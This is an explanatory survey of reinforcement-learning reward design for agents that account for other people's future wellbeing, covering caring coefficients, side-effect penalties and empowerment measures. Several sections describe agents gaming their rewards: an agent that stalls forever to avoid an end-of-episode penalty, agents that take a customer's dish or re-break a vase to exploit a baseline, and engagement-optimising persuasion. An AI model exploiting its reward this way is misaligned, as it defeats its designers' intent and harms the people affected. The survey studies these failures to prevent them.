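# Designing Rewards for Agents That Value Others' Future Wellbeing: Objectives, Discounting and Long Horizons

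## What the designer has to specify

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. The system is called the agent, and the rule that produces the scores is its reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers uses including board games, robot control, pricing, inventory management and the later stages of training a language model.

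A designer usually starts from a task, such as winning a game or filling an order, and the objective accounts for other people only if the designer includes them. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start from a warning by the AI researcher Dario Amodei and co-authors that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Delay makes this problem worse, because much of an agent's effect on people appears only after it has finished, when somebody needs the tool it took away or the skill it made unnecessary.

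### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the set of states. A state describes the whole situation at one moment.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken a certain action in a certain state.
- r, the reward function, which turns a step (state, action, next state) into a number.
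- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) glosses it as "the value of time".

A policy is the agent's way of acting: a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes with an element of chance. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from some moment on, with the later ones shrunk:

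return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The value function, V^π(s), is the average return an agent gets if it starts in state s and follows policy π. Training aims to find an optimal policy, which has the highest possible value in every state. Some processes have terminal states, which the agent can never leave and where it receives no further reward. For a worker, going home at the end of the shift would be a terminal state.

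A value function is defined for a particular agent's task and way of acting, so the same state can be worth a lot to one agent and little to another.

Does every aim fit this mould? Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that it does: anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true for that to hold. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and prove that five conditions are necessary and sufficient. Four come from classical utility theory:

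- The preferences rank every pair of options, if only as equals.
- They contain no cycles.
- Mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same odds, leaves their order alone.
- For any option that ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them but must not reverse it. If all five conditions hold, the aim can be expressed as a Markovian reward (one that depends only on the latest step) together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

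These conditions are harder to accept when the aim is somebody's good than when it is winning a board game. A designer who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be ranked against each other violates the first. Using a fixed discount factor also conflicts with a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and goes downhill, even if the totals are equal. If the two lives contain the same years in a different order, any fixed discount factor γ below 1 gives the declining life a higher score, because its good years come first. At γ = 1 the two lives tie. A designer who wants the improving life to score higher therefore has to include the earlier years in the state, so that the reward function can take account of them.

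### A workshop with one key

Alamdari and colleagues built a small simulated workshop that shows the problem with a task-only reward. Two workers must each make a box. Each needs wood, a hammer and access to the factory, which has only one key. The key can be kept in either of two places. Workers lose one point per step, so the fastest work scores best. Neither may leave before making a box, but the first worker may leave with the key, and then the second cannot make one.

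Suppose the designer rewards the first worker only for its own task. The worker could make its box, put the key in one of the key's two places and leave. If it skips the detour to return the key, it makes the same box and reaches the same exit but loses fewer points. The shorter plan therefore has the higher return, and training moves the agent towards it. In the best case for the second worker, the key's place is exactly on the way out and putting the key down loses no points. Both plans then have the same return, and chance determines whether the first worker returns the key.

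Adjusting the discount factor does not help. A γ close to 1 gives more weight to the first worker's own later steps, but the second worker's lost day begins after the first worker has reached a terminal state and can collect no more reward. More training only makes the first worker find the short route more reliably. The agent that Alamdari and colleagues trained on this reward left with the key.

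The designer could give the agent a bonus for putting the key back, but that solves the problem only for keys. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot chef in a student kitchen, which should clean up after cooking, leave some milk for the others and keep allergens away from the ingredients of people who react to them. Each of these could have its own bonus, but the list would still omit anything the designer had not thought of. The alternative is to score the state in which the agent leaves the kitchen by how well the next people can use it.

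*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the workshop paper, explains that an agent in the real world often cannot make people cooperate consistently, if at all. The paper therefore treats everyone else as part of the environment, with fixed habits, and leaves all the learning to the acting agent. This simplification will matter later, because real people change in response to what an agent does.

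### Three meanings of another person's good

To score the next person's wellbeing, the designer has to define wellbeing. Philosophers have long disagreed about the definition, and there are three main candidates for use in a reward.

Felt wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain in a person's experience. Hedonism is the view that nothing else makes a life good. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you lay plugged in. Many people would refuse, apparently because they want to do things such as write a novel, not merely have the experience of doing them.

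On the second view, a person is well off to the extent that they get what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists turned to preferences because choices are visible, whereas pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare. The entry also includes cases where satisfied preferences are a poor measure of wellbeing. In one, Derek Parfit imagined a drug that brings no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, with a free supply always at hand. The addict satisfies a great many desires but had no reason to start taking the drug.

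Agency is a person's ability to choose and reach a range of goals, whichever goals they choose. It is close to the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen pioneered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* describes this approach as looking at "what people are able to do and to be". Some philosophers think autonomy in itself makes a life go better. A designer can also care about agency because it lets people pursue their own good when nobody else knows what that is.

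The three often rise and fall together, but they diverge when a helper does a task for someone who wanted to learn it. For example, a pupil who is stuck on a fraction problem might ask for the answer but also want to be able to do fractions alone by the summer. If the helper supplies the answer, the pupil probably feels better at once. This satisfies the pupil's preference for the answer but not the preference to learn. The pupil's agency doesn't increase, and may shrink if asking becomes a habit.

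*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials that come close to this case. In the first, people worked through fifteen fraction problems. One group had a chatbot in a sidebar for the first twelve and could ask it for the answers; the other group had no help. The chatbot group solved more problems while it had access. The researchers then removed the chatbot for the last three problems, and that group solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the unaided group.

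That gap is probably too wide. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but the chatbot could help weak participants pass that test. A second trial screened everyone beforehand. Its solve rates were 71% and 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Among the people with the chatbot, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use it, though, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers lowered the solve rate. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and the participants were online recruits who may not have been very motivated to learn fractions.

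Agency is not the right measure for every case. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask what kind of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, while someone who has said they want to get better needs a different sort of help. A reward that counted only what people can do unaided would push the agent to teach both of them, which would justifiably annoy the person who only wanted the code.

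### The choices, in order

A designer who wants the reward to cover other people's futures has to decide whose future counts, what to measure, how to combine the measurements for different people, how to weight delay, and where the training signal comes from. The first three decisions correspond to what Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum mainly discusses machines that follow society's ethical views, but he argues that similar questions arise for a designer who builds in a fixed ethical view instead.

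He also argues that the designer cannot leave these decisions to the machine, because any procedure for deciding who counts has to start from somebody's views, and whoever sets up the procedure chooses whose views those are. For example, women first got the vote in the United States and elsewhere because men, who already had it, voted to extend it.

The widest of the five choices is whose future counts. In the workshop, the answer could be the next worker, everyone who will need the key this month, or the customers waiting for boxes. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car, whose passengers gain from speed while almost everyone else gains from lower energy use. He cites a study in which the programming alone changed energy efficiency per mile by 13%. A car that learns its driving style from its passengers in effect leaves everyone else out. Askell and Carlsmith similarly distinguish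 the people on whose behalf Claude acts from third parties whose interests it should still weigh. People not yet born are the easiest to omit. Living people tend to give them little weight, and a system that learns from the living will probably do the same unless the designer gives future generations standing at the start.

Second, the designer has to choose whether to measure felt wellbeing, satisfied preferences, agency, or some mixture of them. This choice depends partly on the first, since nobody can ask unborn people how they feel or observe what they choose.

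The designer has to decide how to combine different people's rewards, which have no common unit. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues fixes a reward function only up to a positive scale factor, so multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. In a sum over several people, however, it gives that person ten times the influence. Alamdari and colleagues list this among the limits of their method and note that the weights that could correct for it are difficult to set. The designer must also decide whether a large gain for one person can make up for a loss to another.

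The designer also has to specify the discount factor, γ, for delayed outcomes. In Bowling and colleagues' account, γ is part of the aim because the preferences determine it. Adjusting it to make training run smoothly can therefore change which policy is best. For the second worker, γ determines how much less a lost day counts because it comes later.

Finally, the designer has to choose how to obtain a number for the others' future wellbeing. The first worker's training run ends at the door, before the second worker has done anything, so the designer has to wait, simulate what follows or estimate it. Rawat distinguishes control, which is finding the best policy, from prediction, which is estimating what a given policy will earn. Training the first worker is a control problem, but scoring it requires a prediction about somebody else. This is easy in a simulated workshop, where the designer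 can run the second worker's shift as often as necessary, but nobody has such a simulator for a pupil's next ten years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled studies can measure whether people gain skills, but not at the scale on which people use AI, while usage records have the scale but do not show whether anyone learned. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has a set of possible value functions for the others, with a probability for each. They suggest obtaining one through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leave that work open. They warn that if the estimates are wrong, designers may believe that a policy sustains people's wellbeing when it does not.

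## Adding other people's expected returns to the reward

The first worker in the workshop leaves with the key because nothing that happens after it leaves affects its score. Alamdari and colleagues change this by adding a bonus to the acting agent's last step. The size of the bonus depends on how well other people can expect to do from the state the agent leaves behind. They assume that the acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, and that the others then come in and follow their usual habits. The designer has to do three things:

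- List possible value functions for the people who come next. Each one takes the state in which the acting agent stopped and gives the return that somebody can expect from there.
- Give each value function a probability. The list can contain one function per person, several guesses about the same person, or a mixture, so the designer does not need to know how many people will come.
- Average the functions using those probabilities, multiply by a weight, and add the result to the reward for the acting agent's last step.

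For a step that takes the agent from state s to state s′ by action a, the new reward is:

α₁·r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′), if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the original task reward, P(V) is the probability of value function V, and Σ sums over the list. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ weight the task reward and other people's expected return, respectively. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 recovers the original task reward, and setting α₁ = 0 makes the task irrelevant. A value function can also account for the next person starting somewhere other than where the acting agent stopped, for example at the entrance instead of the exit.

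Alamdari and colleagues still train the agent with Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state. A larger bonus at the door raises the estimates for earlier actions that led to the bonus, such as putting the key down.

The designer can give each person a separate coefficient, or replace the average with either the worst case on the list or the return of the worst-off person. Another version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the acting agent's starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving people worse off than it found them but gains nothing for leaving them better off. If the same value function covers both the milk and the oven, the agent could still use up the milk and make up for it by cleaning the oven.

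### From side effects to other people

The bonus grew out of research on side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty β·d from the reward at every step, where d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average, over all states of the environment, of how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner gets a large penalty, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

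The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can gain by stopping other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues found that, in a simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt then puts it back to break, because the vase would have broken anyway. To address these problems, the researchers compared each action with doing nothing for that one step and projected the consequences of both forward.

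That remedy can fail when the harm is delayed. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and it recovers none of that penalty by closing the door, because its actions are now compared with doing nothing, which would leave the door open and the vase broken.

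Other researchers measured what the agent could still achieve, a broader measure than which states it could still reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise any change, up or down, in the agent's ability to score well on a set of other reward functions. In small test worlds, randomly chosen functions were enough to prevent several kinds of damage. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single randomly generated function could prevent such damage in a larger simulated world.

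Krakovna and colleagues (2020) replace the penalty with a bonus for being able to do possible future tasks. The bonus is β·Σ F(i)·Vᵢ*(s), where F(i) is the probability of task i and Vᵢ* is the best return the agent could get on it. The agent receives the whole bonus in a terminal state and (1−γ) times the bonus at every other step, because the researchers treat 1−γ as the chance that the current task ends at that step. The bonus brings back the sushi problem, since an agent that may need the food later is rewarded for taking it from the person eating it. To prevent this, the researchers give no bonus for tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy such as doing nothing.

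At γ = 1, the agent receives the added reward only in the terminal state. Without the default policy, the formula then matches that of Alamdari and colleagues, except that every value function belongs to the acting agent. All these methods protect the acting agent's own options, so they protect other people only to the extent that those people share its abilities and needs.

In the conference version of their paper, Alamdari and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulated kitchen, where each action subtracts a point and a second cook comes in after the acting agent. The table gives the extra steps for the acting agent and then for the next cook, compared with the steps each would take if it started from the original state and ignored everyone else.

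| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0, cannot cook | 0, cannot cook | 0, cannot cook | 0, 0 |
| Task plus the acting agent's own future returns | 1, 0 | 1, cannot cook | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Task plus the next cook's expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, both bonuses lead the agent to close the fridge, which keeps the food from spoiling. The two bonuses lead to different behavior in the peanut case, where the next cook has an allergy and needs a disinfected kitchen, which takes two steps. The acting agent has no allergy and would need only one step of cleaning. In the salt case, an agent that plans for its own return puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to get it. In the cookies case, the agent turns on the oven unasked before leaving, which saves the next cook two steps.

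In these tests, the acting agent knew the next cook's value function exactly. The tests therefore show which behaviour the reward favours when the estimates are right, but not how quickly the behaviour gets worse when the estimates are wrong.

If nobody can supply the other person's value function, the agent could use its own instead. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the agent constructs an imaginary state in which it has swapped places with the other party, and estimates that state's value to itself. It then combines this estimate with its ordinary one, using a selfishness weight between 0 and 1. In one test, a robot shared a room with a wandering cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. Robots with a lower selfishness weight injured the cat less often, but took longer to learn to survive, because injuring the cat removed the only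 danger in the room. In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less than the one before, and a weight of 0.5 gave the most equal division.

The method works only when the two parties share the relevant rewards. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into the wall, but a cat would not benefit from doing so. They also programmed the swap by hand, and it used the cat's position even when the robot could not see the cat.

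Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, combined a similar empathy term with a side-effect penalty. They based their test world on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The task reward covers only reaching a goal quickly. In one layout, the occupied vat stood on the shortest path. An agent with the task reward alone freed the person in 98.7% of episodes late in training, because it smashed the vat to get through. Adding the side-effect penalty reduced the rate to 0.3%, because the agent then left the vat intact. Adding the empathy term as well raised the rate to 99.8%.

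This result is a good argument against treating low impact as a substitute for concern for people. In a layout where freeing the person required a detour, Tong and colleagues found that the combined reward again reached 99.8%, while an agent using the 2019 method did poorly. But their agent also judges the person's position by its own experience, which works here because the agent can get trapped in a vat too.

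### How much weight to give

Alamdari and colleagues trained the first worker in the workshop about 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At zero, it left with the key. Once α₂ was above zero, it returned the key on its way out, and at higher values it left the key near the entrance and carried extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory for the second worker. Leaving the extra wood reduced its own reward by 12 points, and the combined reward of the two workers went down.

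If there is no discounting and the value functions are correct, the combined reward must be highest when both coefficients are 1, because the acting agent's score then equals the combined reward. A large coefficient leads to wasteful help. At α₂ = 3, for example, the agent gains by giving up two points to save the second worker one point.

Giving one person's returns a large coefficient can also leave a third person worse off. In another of their experiments, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points when somebody walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the acting agent crosses the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces another walker to take the longer path too. If the fence prevents one trespass, it is worth building when 20 times the owner's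 coefficient exceeds 50 plus the other walker's extra steps, so the coefficient must be somewhere above 2.5.

A bonus at the end is no use when people need the key while the acting agent is still working. For that situation, Alamdari and colleagues add up everyone's rewards at each step:

α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ·Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ)·rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

Here rᵢⱼ is one guess at person i's reward function, and P(rᵢⱼ) is its probability. The designer now needs reward functions instead of value functions, and the other people still follow fixed policies.

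In the workshop version, both workers start at the same corner. The second worker follows a script: it takes the key if it is available, collects a hammer and wood, and waits near the exit for the key if it has everything else. If the key never comes back, it loses 100 points. With α₁ = 1, the trained agent behaved in one of three ways depending on α₂:

| Acting agent's behaviour | Acting agent's reward | Second worker's reward | Total | Range of α₂ |
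|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 | below 1/90 |
| Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 | 1/90 to 1 |
| Lets the second worker use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 | above 1 |

The switching points follow from the rewards. The acting agent's score for each behaviour is its own reward plus α₂ times the second worker's. Leaving with the key and returning it score the same when

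−24 − 123α₂ = −25 − 33α₂

This gives 90α₂ = 1, or α₂ = 1/90. Returning the key costs the acting agent one point and saves the second worker 90, so even a very small coefficient is enough. Using the key first and letting the second worker go first score the same when

−25 − 33α₂ = −33 − 25α₂

This gives 8α₂ = 8, or α₂ = 1. By waiting, the acting agent loses eight points and keeps the second worker from losing eight, so a coefficient above 1 only changes who waits.

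Any coefficient between 0.02 and 0.99 produces the same behaviour here, so the designer does not need to set it precisely. The range is wide because returning the key helps the second worker much more than it sets back the acting agent. If the difference were smaller, the designer would have less room for error. These experiments used γ = 1. Discounting would raise the coefficient needed for the agent to return the key, because the second worker benefits only after the acting agent has taken its extra step.

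### The agent that never finishes

In the workshop, a worker loses a point for every step, so the second worker's expected return is negative even if the first worker leaves everything in perfect order. The "bonus" at the end is therefore a penalty, which the acting agent can avoid by never reaching a terminal state. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and simple algebra shows when it arises.

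Suppose that the others' expected return when the agent finishes is −L, that their coefficient is α, and that each step costs the acting agent c points, with α₁ = 1. If it finishes on the next step, its return is

−c − γαL

If it never finishes, its return is

−c − γc − γ²c − … = −c/(1−γ)

Both include the cost c of the next step. Taking that away leaves −γαL for finishing and −γc/(1−γ) for never finishing. Never finishing is therefore better when

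c < (1−γ)αL

For example, suppose γ = 0.99, α = 1, L = 150 and c = 1. The right-hand side is 1.5, which exceeds 1, so the agent stalls. Finishing at once gives a return of −149.5, finishing on the hundredth step gives about −118.3, and never finishing gives −100. An agent that learned to maximize this reward would wander round the workshop indefinitely, and the second worker would never get to start. Raising the caring coefficient α strengthens the incentive to stall. At α = 0.5, the right-hand side is only 0.75, and the agent finishes.

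At γ = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so no positive penalty per step can be below it. Alamdari and colleagues prove a more general result. If γ = 1, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to reach a terminal state from any state, then every optimal policy finishes with probability 1. Suppose an optimal policy had some chance of never finishing. It would then have some chance of losing points forever, so without discounting its expected return would be minus infinity. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected return, however large the penalty at the end, so the policy that might never finish cannot be optimal.

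All the experiments in their 2021 paper used γ = 1, so they could not have revealed the problem. The conditions of the proof are also easy to break. Even at γ = 1, the agent can stall if it can wait somewhere without losing reward. It can also stall if α₁ = 0, because it then cares only about others, and its own losses give it no reason to stop waiting.

A designer who wants to keep γ below 1 could use the (1−γ) factor from the future-task method and subtract that fraction of the final penalty at every step before the end. If the agent idles in a state where the others' prospects are equally poor, these smaller penalties add up to 148.5 in the example, the same as the final penalty. The agent then gets −248.5 if it never finishes, and still gets −149.5 if it finishes at once.

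The reward for agents acting at the same time also removes much of the incentive, because it counts the second worker's losses as they happen, whether or not the acting agent has finished. Alamdari and colleagues note that this reward can also cover people who come later, if the acting agent keeps receiving it until everyone has reached a terminal state.

### Limits of the design

People rarely take turns as neatly as the two workers do. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that their two-stage setting reasonably approximates a household robot working while the residents are out, but not most situations. The design also lacks a source of realistic value functions.

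The lack of a common scale for different people's rewards matters here too. Multiplying the second worker's rewards by ten would lower the switching points to 1/900 and 1/10, so an agent with α₂ = 0.5 would stand aside for the second worker instead of taking the key first and returning it. A mistakenly negative coefficient is worse still, since it rewards the agent for harming people's prospects.

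A person's prospects also depend on what they know. If the first worker puts the key in the other permitted place, a value function that assumes everyone knows where the key is will overestimate how well the second worker can do. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) shows that an existing method for avoiding physical side effects can also prevent some harmful effects on people's knowledge and beliefs, but only in certain cases.

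In their 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues apply the same reward to pluralistic alignment, which aims to make an AI system fit the varied values of many people. They also define a well-aligned agent as one that pursues its own goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the whole group, and that protects people's agency where their welfare depends on reaching their goals. Such an agent does not have to obey social norms for their own sake, but it may often follow them because they serve the group's welfare.

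The paper also lets each coefficient represent either an individual or a group. The designer could give more weight to groups with lower expected returns, or use a voting method to combine the members' value functions into one for the group. Both methods still require estimates of others' expected returns, and the paper reports no new experiments.

### Tests in traffic and in a video game

Other researchers have tried similar rewards in more complicated settings, where people and agents act at the same time. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated a vehicle trying to join a busy motorway. They arranged the traffic so that no single autonomous car could make room for it by yielding. Each autonomous car's reward had separate weights for its own driving, for the other autonomous cars, and for human drivers, with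 nearby drivers counting more than distant ones. A successful merge earned an extra point.

The altruistic cars improved both safety and traffic flow compared with cars that considered only themselves. But Toghi and colleagues found that overly altruistic cars made traffic flow worse, much as the overhelpful worker lowered the combined reward in the workshop. The human drivers were simulated, and their utility was easy to measure, such as speed.

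In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked with real people playing *Honor of Kings*, a five-against-five video game. They started from an objective of the same form, the agent's expected return plus α times the human's. The human's reward measured goals that players care about, such as a higher personal score or more exciting moments, so an agent that won the match by taking over would score badly on that reward.

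Simply adding the human's reward to the agent's caused problems in training, because good players achieve many of their goals without help and the agent received credit for those goals even when it had done nothing useful. It could then learn the wrong behaviour and even become worse at the game. Gao and colleagues therefore first estimated how well the human would do alongside an ordinary agent, then trained the new agent on gains above that baseline. They also kept some training matches without humans to preserve the agent's skill at winning.

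Gao and colleagues tested the result with 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. With the new agents as teammates, the less skilled half came closer to the stronger players' results on their own goals, and most participants said they had a better experience. This is the best evidence here that the approach can work with real people. However, the agents received rewards only during the match, so nothing that happened to the players afterwards counted, such as whether they played better in later games without the agents' help.

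## Rewarding what people will be able to do

Alamdari and colleagues' reward requires an estimate of how well other people can expect to do, which depends on what those people want. A designer who does not know this can instead reward the agent for what those people will be able to do. The agent then scores higher for leaving many goals within their reach, whichever of those goals they turn out to have.

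### The case for options and the case against

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that a person's goals are difficult to infer from their behaviour. People may not know their goals, may change them, or may act in ways that do not serve the goals they state, and an agent that optimises a wrong guess can do harm. The paper compares a good assistant to a parent, who prepares a child to make decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome.

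The agent can also change people's goals. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes platforms that learn which emotional states increase engagement and personalise their persuasion. As with Parfit's addict, satisfying a preference that a platform has created may not leave the person better off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly warns that optimising an assistant for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' long-term empowerment. A reward based on satisfaction would score both outcomes highly.

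*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that wellbeing requires agency and proposes judging an AI system's actions by their effect on people's later freedom to choose and achieve valuable goals.

A designer who rejects that view can still value options as a means. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) observe that agents with very different goals tend to need the same things, such as resources and continued existence. They cite a theorem by Turner and co-authors that compares an action leading to one set of possible futures with an action leading to a matching set plus some extra ones. For most ways of choosing a reward function at random, the second action is more likely to be the best. An agent that knows nothing about a person's goal therefore has a reason to keep the larger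 set open.

The main objection is that having more options is not the same as being better off. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer holiday destinations to choose from, but nobody wants an assistant that stops families from having children. Similarly, a person who takes a demanding job or moves abroad gives up many options for one they value more. The theorem does not answer this objection, because it concerns goals chosen at random and the family has already chosen its goal. Rewarding options is easiest to defend when the agent knows little about a person, and harder to defend once the person has made up their mind.

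### Empowerment as channel capacity

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of how much influence someone's actions have on later states. It builds on mutual information, written I(a; s′), which is the amount of uncertainty about the later state s′ that an observer loses, on average, by learning the action a. The unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

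empowerment = max I(a; s′), over all probability distributions for a

Here a can be a single action or a sequence of n actions, and s′ is the state afterwards. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity because it is also the most information a person could send through the world by acting on it.

When every action has a definite result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results. Someone who can press one of four switches, each for a different lamp, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four switches turn on the same lamp, they have 0 bits.

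The calculation is easy for one action, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of actions. A person who can move in four directions or stay put has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten moves, and the designer needs a model of what each one leads to. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, avoids working through every sequence by simulating random behaviour and measuring how much the final states vary, though it still needs a simulator.

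A larger problem is that empowerment gives equal weight to influence that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and an assistant chooses between two interfaces:

- The first blocks all four goals but gives the person seven switches, none of which matters to any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are eight possibilities per step, and empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits.
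- The second freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all. That makes 13 possible courses of events, and empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore provides the useless switches. Adding more switches or more time makes the gap as large as one likes.

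### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues drop the maximum. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later, given how both the person and the agent behave. For each step t, they pick a later state s⁺ at a random distance ahead, with larger distances less likely. The average distance is about 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead. The agent maximises the expected value of

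Σ γᵗ·I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action in state sₜ. The sum gives the agent a reason to help the person reach states from which they will have more influence later.

To estimate this, Myers and colleagues in effect train two neural predictors of later states, only one of which receives the person's current action. The agent's reward is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two predictors assign to the state that follows. If the person's action makes no difference, the predictions match and the reward is zero. The method needs neither a simulator nor a search over action sequences, but the agent must observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error while working with them.

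In the cooking game *Overcooked*, where the agent helped a simulated human, this worked better than the alternatives. In the most cramped of three kitchens, the pair scored about 91, compared with 39 when the agent inferred the human's reward and 5 when it used Assistance via Empowerment. Both of those methods did worse than an agent that acted at random, which scored 69. Myers and colleagues did not test their agent with real people.

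They also prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward, where β measures how consistently the person picks better actions and e is about 2.718. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. The example with useless switches breaks the second assumption, because most of its states differ only in switch positions that nobody cares about.

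Using people's actual behaviour creates another difficulty. Someone who knows exactly what they want and always does the same thing in the same situation has zero effective empowerment, because an observer learns nothing new from their action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe pursuing a goal and maximising this kind of information as opposites, since the second requires some randomness.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether people get what they intended. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface with two goals that delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. They then swap the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces the other. If the person keeps acting as before, the mutual information is 0.9 bits in both cases, although the person now never succeeds. Real people would probably notice the swap and adjust, but that is harder when the results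 of a choice take years to appear.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, extended the estimation method to text. In small games where they could calculate the exact values, their estimates ranked states in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They measured the influence of AI agents, so their work shows that influence can be estimated from text, but not that the estimates are accurate for people. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the people the designer includes, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an agent trained to help one person can reduce a bystander's influence.

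### Counting the states within reach

Franzmeyer and colleagues use simpler measures, which a helper can estimate by watching. They call the party receiving help the leader, and reward the helper for the leader's choice, which they measure in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states in which the leader could be after n steps. A state counts fully even if the leader almost never gets there, and counting becomes impractical when there are very many states.
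- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, meaning how unpredictable that state is. The designer can estimate it by sampling, even when states are continuous.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It is the cheapest to compute, since it requires only the leader's policy, but it assumes that every action leads to a different state.

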